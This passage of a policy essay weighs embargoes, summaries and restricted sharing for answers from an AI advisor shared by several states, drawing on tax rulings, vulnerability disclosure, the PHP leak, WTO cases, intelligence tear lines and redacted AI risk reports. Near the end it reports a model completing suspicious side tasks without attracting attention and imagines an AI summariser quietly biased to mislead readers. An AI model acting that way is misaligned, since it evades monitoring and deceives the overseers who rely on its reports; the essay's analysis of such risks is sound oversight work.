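The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), another American regulator, has a shorter limit. Its staff write no-action letters, which tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement against it if it went ahead with a plan. Under SEC rules, the request and the reply become public promptly unless the company asks for a delay, which can last at most 120 days from the reply. If the staff refuse the delay, the company may withdraw its request before getting an answer. Ginsburg also favoured settling disputes about the disclosure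 of tax rulings at the start. For an advisor, this would be fairer than arguing afterwards, because a member would know how long its secret would be kept before deciding whether to ask.

US patents show what can happen when a delay in publication has no final limit. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the inventor files it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, however, a defence agency that believes publication would harm national security can have the office impose a secrecy order. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can keep renewing it for as long as it certifies that the national interest requires secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks the orders, has counted more than 5,000 in force at once. Some of those inventions may well be dangerous to publish, but the agency that wants the secrecy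 also certifies the need for it, and if nobody objects, the secrecy continues. If an advisor's members could renew embargoes in this way, the military answers would be the most likely to stay secret, although the other members have the most reason to want to see them.

Someone other than the asker should therefore decide on extensions, but it is hard to choose who. The other members cannot judge a request properly without reading the answer, and the operator may depend on the asker for money or staff. A plain vote could be worse, because under the voting shares in MacAskill's plan the United States could extend its own embargoes without anyone else's support. The tax rule works fairly well because it leaves little to decide. The asker has to make the case for an extension, there can be at most two, and the ruling is published if nobody acts.

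### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software face a similar choice. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before the maker fixes it, but if they wait indefinitely, the maker may never fix it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker does so, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. It allows a further 14 days when a fix is almost ready, and cuts the period to 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw. Under section 6110, the completion of a deal can end a postponement early, but no event can shorten the basic wait of 75 to 90 days.

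In July 2025 the team began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the name of the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out, but no technical details. The team wanted to warn firms that build the product into their own, which often install fixes late. An advisor's operator could publish a similar notice for each question, stating who asked it, when, and when the answer will be published. Members could then see at once if an answer failed to appear on its date. The asker would lose little secrecy if the notice left out the subject, though a sudden burst of questions from one member might make its neighbours nervous.

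The AI company Anthropic added a further safeguard in April 2026. Software makers had not yet repaired most of the flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not describe them publicly. It instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports and promised to release the reports themselves within 135 days of notifying the makers. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different string. Once a report is released, readers can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the report by April and has not altered it since.

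An operator could publish a hash of every answer on the day it gave the answer. This would stop anyone from quietly rewriting an answer during the embargo, but it would not prove that the operator had hashed every answer. If the answer is "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both words and see which matches, so the operator would have to add random text to short answers before hashing them.

The comparison with software fails when the first party to learn the secret is not the one that needs to make repairs. Project Zero tells the software's maker first, so that it can repair the flaw while everyone else waits. An AI advisor tells the asker first. For the grid question, the comparison holds because the asker is also the party that needs to make repairs. For the military question, the asker is the attacker, so the embargo gives the attacker the head start that security researchers reserve for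 the defender. The success of 90-day deadlines is therefore good evidence that a fixed date can work, but it is not evidence that a target would be safe for 90 days.

### An embargo that failed

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In October 2026, news of two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server leaked when PHP's developers were about to fix them.

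In 2024 a developer found the first signs of one flaw in PHP while fixing something else, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language. PHP's security team devised several repairs, but some would have broken existing programs, and others required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, and nobody had yet found a way to exploit the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team is now moving towards majority decisions.

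On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. The repair became the foundation's top priority, and the fixes came out 71 days later. A demonstrated danger rather than a deadline changed the pace, so we can't tell from this case whether a deadline would have worked in 2024. The earlier delay shows how long a group can put off a decision when it needs everyone's agreement and nothing happens if it fails to decide. Members that had to agree unanimously before publishing each answer could easily delay in the same way.

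The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC. The foundation says this was two days before the planned release, while *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) says it was one day before. The developers released the fixes on 21 October.

People still dispute who was to blame. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the foundation accused Chainguard, a software company, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks had justified releasing the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up and that releasing the fixes early was the wrong decision. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user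 who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user also admitted breaking the embargo by accident and said they had not known that any restrictions applied.

Attackers may have known about the flaws before the public did. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies had also seen attempts before the release. If Amazon read its evidence correctly, the embargo had failed about three days before anyone noticed a leak.

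The leak turned a routine update into an emergency, and some owners took their websites offline as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). InfoQ describes how, even with the fixes available, people who ran websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the right version. Whittaker concluded at the end of the month that a wave of mass hacking had been largely averted. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

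The timing probably limited the damage, because the fixes were almost ready on 20 October. A leak in mid-August would have left website owners with nothing to install. An advisor's answer could leak at any point, including the day after a government learned of fifty weak points in its grid.

In principle, only the asker and the operator would have an advisor's answer, whereas several security firms and software suppliers were handling the PHP flaws together. But an embargo restrains only those who know about it and accept it, and even they have a reason to break it once they believe an enemy already has the secret. The members should therefore agree beforehand what evidence of a leak would end an embargo early, and who would receive the answer first. Otherwise, the asker would keep hiding the answer from members that could use it to defend themselves, even after a potential attacker had it.

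### Is a year too long?

The most serious objection to an embargo is that AI may shorten the useful life of an answer. If a member can turn an answer into a working weapon or product in weeks, publishing it after a year comes too late to reduce the member's gain. If the hostile asker in the earlier invented example made its whole gain in six months instead of 24, the break-even delay would fall from about 17 months to between five and six. Section 6110's outer limit of 360 days suits mergers, which legal and regulatory work slows down, but it might be far too long for a cyberattack.

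AI also makes it less safe to assume that secrets lose value with time. When researchers found the PHP bugs in 2024, nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. Two years later Calif, with some help from AI, turned them into an attack that Whittaker says could have taken down more than two-thirds of the web. An answer that looks harmless on its publication date could likewise become dangerous when someone uses a better model to analyse it alongside a thousand others. A longer embargo would not solve this, because models will keep improving.

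Defenders of the embargo can reply that AI also shortens the time before someone else discovers the same secret. The PHP Foundation reports that OpenAI independently found the same underlying flaw as Calif and reported it on the same day. Another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to attack it 13 days later. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) recounts a similar case in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. If rivals can find the same answer within days, a hostile asker gains less from keeping it secret for a year, and publishing it early does less harm to an honest asker.

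However, these examples come from areas where several capable teams were searching at once. Calif was auditing PHP under a programme that OpenAI had organised, so the two may have been using similar tools. The VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared on the same day, but one company may have finished earlier and published only when its rival did. As far as anyone knows, the PHP flaws went unexploited for more than a decade before August 2026. Rediscovery seems to happen quickly once the tools are good enough and people are looking in the right place, but it may not happen at all before then.

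Members who share an advisor all have the same tool, so whether one rediscovers another's answer depends mainly on whether it thinks to ask the question. A government that regularly asked for the weak points in its own air defences would probably get much the same list as a hostile neighbour, perhaps on the same day. That would help protect it during the embargo, but not against an attack it had never thought to ask about.

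The objection favours a shorter embargo because the target needs the answer sooner, and the reply favours one because the honest asker has less exclusivity to lose. The grid question is the hard case because an advisor might find a dangerous weakness in minutes, but the country may need years to order and install new equipment, and AI has not shortened that wait nearly as much. With a six-month limit, the government would have to let the operator publish a list of weak points before they were repaired. A government that foresaw this might decide not to ask.

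## The case for publishing a summary at once

Publishing a summary at once avoids the problem that the grid question poses for an embargo. The other members learn the same day that the government asked about its own grid, but they never see the list of weak points, however long the repairs take.

Supporters of this rule can argue that publishing a summary at once keeps most of the threat of punishment. For the military question, the operator can reveal who asked, which member the asker had in mind and what the asker wanted to do, without revealing the method. The other members learn this before the asker has built or used anything, while they are still strong enough to respond. An embargo would give them better evidence, but perhaps too late to act on it.

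A prompt summary can also restore some deterrence by denial, because all the members can consult the same system. Suppose a summary shows that a neighbour has asked for the gaps in a country's air defences. That country can then ask the advisor for the gaps itself, and will probably get much the same list that afternoon. In the earlier invented example, the hostile asker's expected loss was about 14 when answers were published after 12 months. With a prompt summary, it would be about 38 if readers still recognised hostile questions 80% of the time and the target could end the asker's advantage by consulting the advisor itself.

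That case is optimistic because it requires the target to close the gaps at once. An asker that described its own secret aircraft in the question would also get an answer the target could not reproduce. If the target cannot end the advantage, the asker in the example breaks even.

The same shortcut can hurt an honest asker. If the summary of the battery answer revealed that the new material contained sodium, a rival could ask the advisor about cheap sodium batteries and get the recipe the same day. A summary should therefore describe the question and include as little as possible about the answer.

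### How much detail to publish

The table shows what the operator might publish about the three example questions at four levels of detail. The wording is invented.

| Level of detail | Battery question | Grid question | Military question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | A asked a question on 3 March | A asked a question on 3 March | A asked a question on 3 March |
| Subject category | Energy storage | Electricity supply | Defence |
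| One-paragraph gist | A asked for a cheaper material for its own car batteries | A asked where its own grid would fail under attack, and how to repair it | A asked how its aircraft could cross B's border unseen |
| Edited full text | The answer without the formula and the manufacturing steps | The answer without place names and types of equipment | The answer without radar frequencies and flight paths |

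A rival learns from a bare notice only when and how often A asks questions. A wary member cannot tell whether A asked about a battery or a missile, so the notice deters almost nothing.

Publishing a question's subject category does the battery company little harm, since its rivals probably know that it works on energy storage. But "defence" covers both a member repairing its own radar and a member planning to evade someone else's. If the others treat every defence question as hostile, they will punish honest members, and publishing the category has no effect if they ignore it. A hostile asker can also choose a question that falls under a dull category, such as one about the weather over B's border.

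The gist is the lowest level of disclosure that includes whose grid or radar the question concerned. This is the most important detail because it distinguishes a member repairing its own defences from one probing somebody else's. Publishing the gist does carry some risk for the grid's owner, since a saboteur learns that the government is worried and may start looking for the weak points.

An edited full text reveals far more than a gist about the battery and the grid, but when the question is plainly worded, it adds little about the asker's purpose. Full texts are more useful against a member that splits a hostile question into twenty harmless-looking ones. Separate gists would make each question look routine, while the full texts might show that the answers on weather, radio and materials all concern the same stretch of border. The operator could get some of this benefit while disclosing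 less by writing one gist for each series of related questions.

The members could test whether a gist reveals enough before they adopt a rule. They could write gists of invented questions, some hostile and some honest, and count how many of the hostile ones their officials recognised and how many of the honest ones they wrongly judged hostile. In the earlier example, readers had to recognise more than 80% of hostile questions if they could only punish the asker, or about 44% if recognition also ended the asker's gain.

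### Trade law's test of a good summary

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most developed legal standard for a summary of this kind. When a country suspects foreign firms of dumping, which usually means selling abroad for less than at home, it may investigate and impose duties. The domestic firms that complain must hand over figures on their costs, sales and profits. Seeing those figures would help the foreign firms compete, but they also need to know the evidence against them.

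Under Article 6.5 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, the investigating authority must keep information confidential if the party that supplied it shows good cause, but must also require that party to provide a non-confidential summary detailed enough "to permit a reasonable understanding of the substance". In exceptional circumstances the party may say that the information cannot be summarised, but must then explain why.

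The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, interpreted that exception narrowly in *EC–Fasteners*, China's case against European duties on its screws and bolts. A summary is impossible only if every way of presenting the information would either reveal the secret or leave out too much for readers to understand it. Trouble or expense does not excuse a firm from providing one. The answer to the military question may well qualify for the exception from the target's point of view, since only the method would show the target exactly what to repair.

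Two European producers in the case, Agrati and Fontana Luigi, had summarised most of their confidential figures but left gaps. Agrati wrote beside each gap that it could not summarise the information without disclosing it. Fontana Luigi wrote that its information on distribution and prices was "by nature confidential". The Appellate Body rejected both statements because they explained why the information was secret, not why it could not be summarised. Fontana Luigi had summarised some of the kinds of information that Agrati said it could not. The European Commission had accepted the gaps, and the European Union (EU) explained that the other parties had stopped complaining about them.

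A WTO panel was more specific in a case that the United States brought over Chinese duties on American cars. It examined 12 summaries of figures for the Chinese car industry, accepting eight and rejecting four. The eight gave the percentage change from year to year. The panel considered it generally enough to know that production had fallen by half, without knowing whether it had fallen from 100,000 or from a million. Three of the rejected summaries had a graph with no scale on its vertical axis and text that described the trend without giving figures. The fourth left out the most recent period without explanation. China argued that readers could work out some of the missing information from other parts of the file, but the panel held that they should not have to.

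*China–Autos*, Mitchell and Prusa's review of the cars case, asks in its subtitle whether we have "danced this dance before". WTO panels had already faulted China's handling of summaries in disputes over electrical steel (according to the Korean blog disputecase) and chicken (according to *China–Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Measures on Broiler Products*). Since somebody thought these cases worth litigating, they do not show how often summaries fail, but they show that firms left gaps where it suited them and that the authorities meant to check the summaries let the gaps through. In the fasteners and cars cases, the authority was checking summaries from its own side's industry. EU auditors have since found that some of the summaries of tax rulings that member states exchange contain too little detail to be useful.

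The percentages in the cars case suggest how an advisor's members could prevent this. A firm that must fill in a percentage for every year has little room to be vague. The operator could likewise use a form with fixed entries for the asker, the owner of the system asked about, and the purpose. "Radio conditions in mountainous terrain" would not be an acceptable purpose if the answer explained how to fly past B's radar.

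Enforcement could also be stronger than in trade law. The Anti-Dumping Agreement sets no specific penalty for a poor summary, and correction comes late. The EU imposed its duties on Chinese fasteners in January 2009, and the panel did not report until December 2010. A hostile member with almost two years to use an answer would not care much about losing the case. But an advisor's operator holds the answer and can withhold it until the summary is acceptable. The operator should also check every summary without waiting for complaints, because members cannot complain about a question they have no reason to notice.

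The fasteners case also shows a drawback of naming people. The EU had hidden the identities of the European firms behind the complaint because the firms feared commercial retaliation, and the panel accepted this as good cause. With a shared advisor, the members would publish the asker's name precisely so that others could retaliate, and honest askers might reasonably fear retaliation too.

### Tear lines

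Intelligence agencies have to warn people who are not allowed to read their reports. An American agency can do this by writing a less secret version, called a tear line, beneath a line in the report. It can then detach this version and pass it on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set out the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*.

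The facts and judgements in a tear line must be consistent with the original report. The agency may leave out, among other things, its sources and methods, covert action, and information a foreign government supplied on condition of secrecy. Agencies must normally answer a request for a tear line within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. If a report contains raw information about a threat to a particular person or place in the United States, the agency must issue an unclassified tear line with the report and indicate how credible the source is.

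These deadlines show that officials can write summaries of very sensitive material quickly. The last rule would also suit a shared advisor. If an answer describes how to harm an identifiable member, the summary should have to name that member, whatever else the operator leaves out.

Tear lines work well partly because the secret is usually how the agency knows something, while the reader needs to know what is about to happen. The police can guard a bridge without knowing who overheard the plot. An advisor's answers are harder to divide because the secret can also be the useful part, as with the formula for the battery material or a list of gaps in a country's air defences. For punishment, however, the two can be separated about as cleanly as in intelligence work, since the operator can leave out the method.

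The directive is weaker on disputes. Whoever requests a tear line may propose wording, but the agency that wrote the report must approve it. If the agency refuses to provide a tear line, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the same agency. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence. This is tolerable within one government, where everyone has a common superior, but the members of a shared advisor would have none. The asker also should not have the final say over wording that might incriminate it.

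### Redacted safety reports

AI developers have recently begun to publish edited versions of their safety assessments. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

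Keeping the original lets someone check a redaction later, but the law does not require anyone to check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed the law, recommended "trust but verify", including independent checks on developers' safety claims.

Anthropic's policy goes somewhat further. The company says it will disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and try to give a brief reason. It must get an outside review if a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission, decides whether a report meets that description. Many employees see the unredacted version and could object. The trust has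 also been able to request an outside review since April 2026, but Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared the full text of an Anthropic risk report with the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information that mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but one of those passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of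 one passage with little harm, but still concluded that publishing any of the five would not have improved the public's understanding of the risk much.

An outsider with both texts can evidently find small faults and get some of them corrected. But METR states that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out other information it had shared privately. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible gap for a reviewer to ask about, so a reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss it.

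Authors can also leave out things they have not thought of. Anthropic did not consider the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers in its first regular risk report, in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

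An advisor's summaries would be easier to review than a company's risk report. A risk report is meant to describe everything relevant about the company's models, and nobody has a complete list of what that includes. A summary describes one exchange, which the answer record contains in full. The reviewer can read that exchange and write down who might be harmed and how before looking at the summary.

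### Who should write it

The main objection to summaries is that their author can hide what matters. How serious this is depends a good deal on who the author is.

The asker should be able to propose deletions from the summary, as governments can when the IMF publishes reports on their economies, but should not write it. The asker knows best which details are sensitive, since the operator may not realise that a particular temperature reveals a manufacturing process. But the asker also has the strongest motive to mislead and, as the trade cases show, can do so without lying.

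The operator has the full exchange and can work quickly. Its staff may have no stake in most questions, but whichever member provides the most money or the most employees would pressure them. A member that controls more than half the votes, as the United States would in MacAskill's plan, might not need to pressure them.

A neutral official would be harder to influence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how this might work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information about the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote the public report itself. According to METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

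Separating control over facts from control over wording is a good idea, but a shared advisor would need to limit the veto over facts. A hostile asker would use it to remove the target's name, so the veto should not cover the asker, the target or the purpose. The companies also took part voluntarily, and outsiders who depend on permission may have to accept poor terms. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* complained that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive conditions on an outside investigation and then taken credit for its independence. The members would therefore have to guarantee the official's access in the founding agreement.

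Even then, an official who reads every answer knows every member's secrets and becomes an obvious target for spies. Officials also miss things, as IRS staff did when they sometimes failed to recognise which tax rulings were important enough to publish, and an advisor's answers would be much harder to understand than those rulings.

An AI could read a thousand exchanges a day and identify twenty that are related. The members could agree on its instructions, inspect them, and run it again on the same exchange to check whether anyone had altered the summary. If it ran on isolated hardware and the operator deleted its working notes, it would be less likely than an official to disclose what it had read.

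An early experiment shows both kinds of mistake, leaking secrets and blocking harmless answers. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha, 2023) tested a filter on a small question-answering system. The filter answered each question again using only a store of secret texts, and blocked the main system's answer if the two were similar enough. Over more than 190,000 questions, it cut the leakage rate from 0.43 to between 0.23 and 0.26. It also blocked 3% to 4% of harmless answers.

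The language models in this experiment were tiny by present standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. But the filter also needed someone to list the secrets beforehand. When Rollings and colleagues gave it only a quarter of the secret text, it still caught nearly 70% of the secrets but missed the rest. An advisor's answer would often be new to everyone, including the asker, so nobody could have marked its sensitive parts in advance. The AI would have to judge for itself what a rival could use. If it missed just one of fifty weak points in a grid, that might be enough for a saboteur.

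Rollings and colleagues also wanted to keep users from knowing that their filter had removed anything. An advisor's operator should instead mark its deletions, as California requires of AI developers, because members cannot ask for a review if they cannot see that something is missing. The drawback is that a rival can see where to look.

A better model might also be better at writing a misleading summary if someone told it to. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, when instructed to, was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company later told METR that flaws in the experiment had probably exaggerated the result, and the model is some months behind the best current ones. An operator's employee who could change the AI's instructions might get it to describe one member's military questions in slightly duller words than everyone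 else's. Each summary would look accurate, and only someone who compared many of them with the originals would notice the pattern.

Asking the advisor to summarise its own answers would make this worse, because a bias in an answer would probably carry over into the summary. The members would do better to have a different model draft the summaries and an official check each one against the full exchange. The asker could then propose deletions, though not from the fixed entries.

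### Recovering what the author removed

Even an honest and careful author can reveal a secret by accident. In the cars case, the United States argued that China should have published average figures per company instead of percentage changes. The WTO panel pointed out that readers who knew the number of companies could then multiply each average by that number and recover the confidential total. If, hypothetically, eight companies made an average of 50,000 cars each, the industry made 400,000.

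The author therefore has to consider what readers already know. The IRS's test, which assumes a reader who knows the industry, would be too weak here, because an advisor's members would have AI models that could read every summary the operator had published, together with patents, satellite photographs and job advertisements. Rollings and colleagues leave to future work the problem of protecting secrets from readers who combine many pieces of information.

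The advisor itself may be the best tool for working out what was removed from a rival's answer. A member could give it the edited text and ask what the missing passages probably contained. The operator would log that question and publish a summary of it, and the embarrassment might deter members from asking. But a member with its own capable model could try the same thing in private.

Before publishing a summary, the operator could try the attack itself by giving the draft and all earlier summaries to the strongest model available and asking it to reconstruct the deleted details. If the model succeeded, the operator would cut more and try again. This would catch mistakes like the one with the averages. It would not protect an old summary against a model built two years later, and the operator cannot withdraw a text that every member has already copied.

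That is a strong reason to prefer a gist to an edited full text. An edited answer to the grid question might contain ten pages of engineering from which a later model could work out the missing place names. A gist that describes only the question gives the model almost nothing to infer them from. It can still leak a secret if the question contains one, as when a company asks whether a particular compound would work in its batteries, but the operator could then describe the purpose and leave out the compound.

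## The case for sharing full answers with some members only

Members that see only a gist have to trust whoever wrote it. Under a compartment rule, a cleared group can read certain answers in full on the day the asker gets them, while the other members see little or nothing. The cleared group can check the answers, judge what the asker wanted them for, and respond while there is still time. The group excludes the asker's commercial rivals and the governments most likely to sabotage the asker's grid.

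### The bank vault

The best argument for sharing full answers with only some members comes from Carnegie and Carson, who consider why a government with evidence against a rule-breaker does not simply remove the sensitive details and publish the rest. One reason is that those details are often what makes the evidence useful. A peacekeeping mission that hears only that somebody has broken a ceasefire can neither confirm it nor look for more evidence. The other reason is that the government usually has a stake in the outcome, so a conclusion published without the details looks like an unsupported accusation. A summary of an advisor's answer also often leaves out what makes the answer useful, and it invites the same suspicion unless a neutral official writes it.

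Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that can keep secrets. Governments give it sensitive material, which it stores securely, with rules on which staff may read it and penalties for leaks. Its experts check the material against other sources, then announce their conclusion to everyone but keep the details secret. Because sharing is less risky, governments share more, and states considering breaking the rules have more reason to expect discovery. With a shared advisor, the equivalent gain would be that members asked questions they would otherwise avoid. For example, a government might ask about its grid if only three allies, and none of its enemies, would read the reply.

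This argument only partly supports compartments, because the readers in Carnegie and Carson's vault are the organisation's own staff, not a group of friendly states. Carnegie and Carson think sharing with friends alone usually achieves much less. For example, American officials who want the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to act against a country might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence. But they would need support on the agency's board from countries such as Ghana and Estonia, which would not have seen it. Members in a compartment would have the same difficulty if they discovered a hostile question to the advisor and needed other members' votes to punish the asker.

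Carnegie and Carson make a second argument for a small audience in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how common violations are and making each one look more threatening to other states. If all ten members sharing an advisor learned that four had asked military questions, the other six might decide they need to ask some too. A small group could deal with the four privately, but it could also privately decide to do nothing, especially if the four were friends.

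### What happened when institutions learned to keep secrets

According to data that Carnegie and Carson collected, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information confidentially. They tested their theory in war crimes, nuclear weapons, trade and foreign investment. They used interviews, archives and statistics, largely to compare the periods before and after an organisation changed how it protected secrets.

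In the war crimes case, satellite photographs and intercepted messages could help prosecutors at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia find mass graves and show who had given orders, but releasing them was dangerous. When Germany published drone photographs, Serbian leaders learned what its drones could see and returned to the graves to remove the evidence. The United States had helped set up and fund the tribunal, but it withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to the killings.

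The tribunal then strengthened its protections. Its Rule 70 let the prosecutor accept secret information only as a lead to other evidence, and barred the prosecutor from revealing it without the provider's consent. The United States began to share more, which helped the prosecutor indict Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, in May 1999. The protections probably mattered, but NATO was bombing Yugoslavia by then, so the American government had another strong reason to want the indictment.

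The nuclear case is closer to a military question put to an advisor. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they kept quiet. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, used new data on the intelligence governments gave the IAEA and every known case of a country pursuing nuclear weapons. They found that when the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

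That is encouraging, but the end of the Cold War complicates the comparison. Carnegie and Carson think it made it politically possible for the agency to reform. It also changed which countries wanted nuclear weapons and who could press them to stop. Although Carnegie and Carson control for other influences, a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects of the reform from these other changes.

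They report that protection improved similarly in trade disputes. In foreign investment disputes, however, leaks and a crisis of legitimacy weakened confidentiality at ICSID, the World Bank body where companies bring claims against governments. Limits on which members see an advisor's answers could come under the same pressure, since members that never see the answers would have little reason to defend the secrecy.

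The officials Carnegie and Carson interviewed generally considered their organisations' protections reliable, particularly in small bodies with a narrow task. One admitted that members expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of the organisation's systems, but thought the protections were still useful because they kept nearly everyone else out. This is less reassuring for an advisor, because the few states able to break in would probably also be the ones best able to use its answers on military questions.

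Carnegie and Carson also warn that vaults create a new kind of power. Nobody outside a government knows what intelligence it has chosen not to share. It can influence which countries an organisation investigates by reporting its rivals' violations but not its friends' or its own. An advisor's answer record would remove part of this power, because the operator would have every answer whether or not the asker wanted to share it. But cleared members would gain a similar power, because they could warn outsiders about a rival's hostile question and keep quiet about an ally's.

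### How allies divide their secrets

Intelligence alliances have decades of experience using compartments to limit who can read a document. A reader must have both a clearance, which a government grants after investigating the person, and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that document. Even a general with the highest clearance has no right to read a report on a subject outside their job.

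Markings on the document then limit which countries may have it. "REL TO USA, GBR" on an American report allows officials to release it to Britain but not to Canada, and "NOFORN" rules out all foreigners. Finally, under originator control, nobody who receives a report may pass it on without permission from the agency that supplied it. This makes the first exchange easier, because the United States can give Britain a report without worrying that Britain will give it to somebody the United States trusts less.

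Five Eyes, the closest of these alliances, consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement in which Britain and the United States agreed to share their work on intercepted communications unless one of them asked for an exception. NATO's 32 members trust each other less, so each country decides what to contribute. NATO sorts its documents into four levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, and recipients need the originator's consent to release them outside the alliance.

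The choice of default would matter for an advisor too. If cleared members could read everything except what the operator agreed to exclude, a hostile asker would have to request an exception to keep a secret, and the request might arouse suspicion. If members could read only what the asker released, the asker could keep its secret by doing nothing.

A country that supplies intelligence has considerable power over those that rely on it, including its allies. In the mid-1980s the United States cut the flow of intelligence to New Zealand after its government refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, during a war, while it pressed Ukraine to negotiate. Neither country could compel the United States to keep sharing.

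It is also unclear who would count as the originator of an advisor's answer. The asker wrote the question, the operator ran the system, and the answer to the military question describes the target's weaknesses. If the members copied alliance practice without thinking about this, they would probably treat the asker as the originator. A member that had asked how to get past its neighbour's radar could then veto a warning to the neighbour.

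### The source nobody could question

The Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball shows how restricted access can keep a mistake from being caught. He arrived in Germany in 1999, asked for asylum, and falsely told the German intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Germany passed almost 100 reports on him to the American military's intelligence agency but refused to let American officers question him, and only one American official met him before the war.

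The reports nevertheless became the main basis for American claims about the mobile laboratories, and the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented them to the UN Security Council in February 2003. UN inspectors searched the site that Curveball had described and found nothing to support his story. The invasion began in March 2003. CIA officers did not get to interview him until March 2004, when they concluded that he had invented his story. He admitted this to the *Guardian* in 2011.

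The presidential commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, did not blame the restriction alone. Some intelligence officers in Germany, Britain and the United States had doubted Curveball, but American analysts wanted to believe him, and the doubts did not reach Powell. George Tenet, who then ran the CIA, denied that anyone had told him of them. The restriction still made the mistake much harder to correct, because the people relying on Curveball could not test him, and those who could question him did not decide how the Americans used his reports.

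A false answer from an advisor would be easier to check than Curveball's claims were, because any cleared member could ask the system the same question again. But the cleared members would be a small group, probably with similar suspicions. If the advisor gave one of them a false answer that an outside government was preparing an attack, the others might well believe it, and the accused government, the only one that knew the answer was false, would not have seen it.

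### Who got the strongest AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States began to decide which allies could use the most capable American AI models. Those decisions show what can happen when one country controls who is inside the group. They do not test a disclosure rule, because they concerned access to models rather than to answers that another country had obtained.

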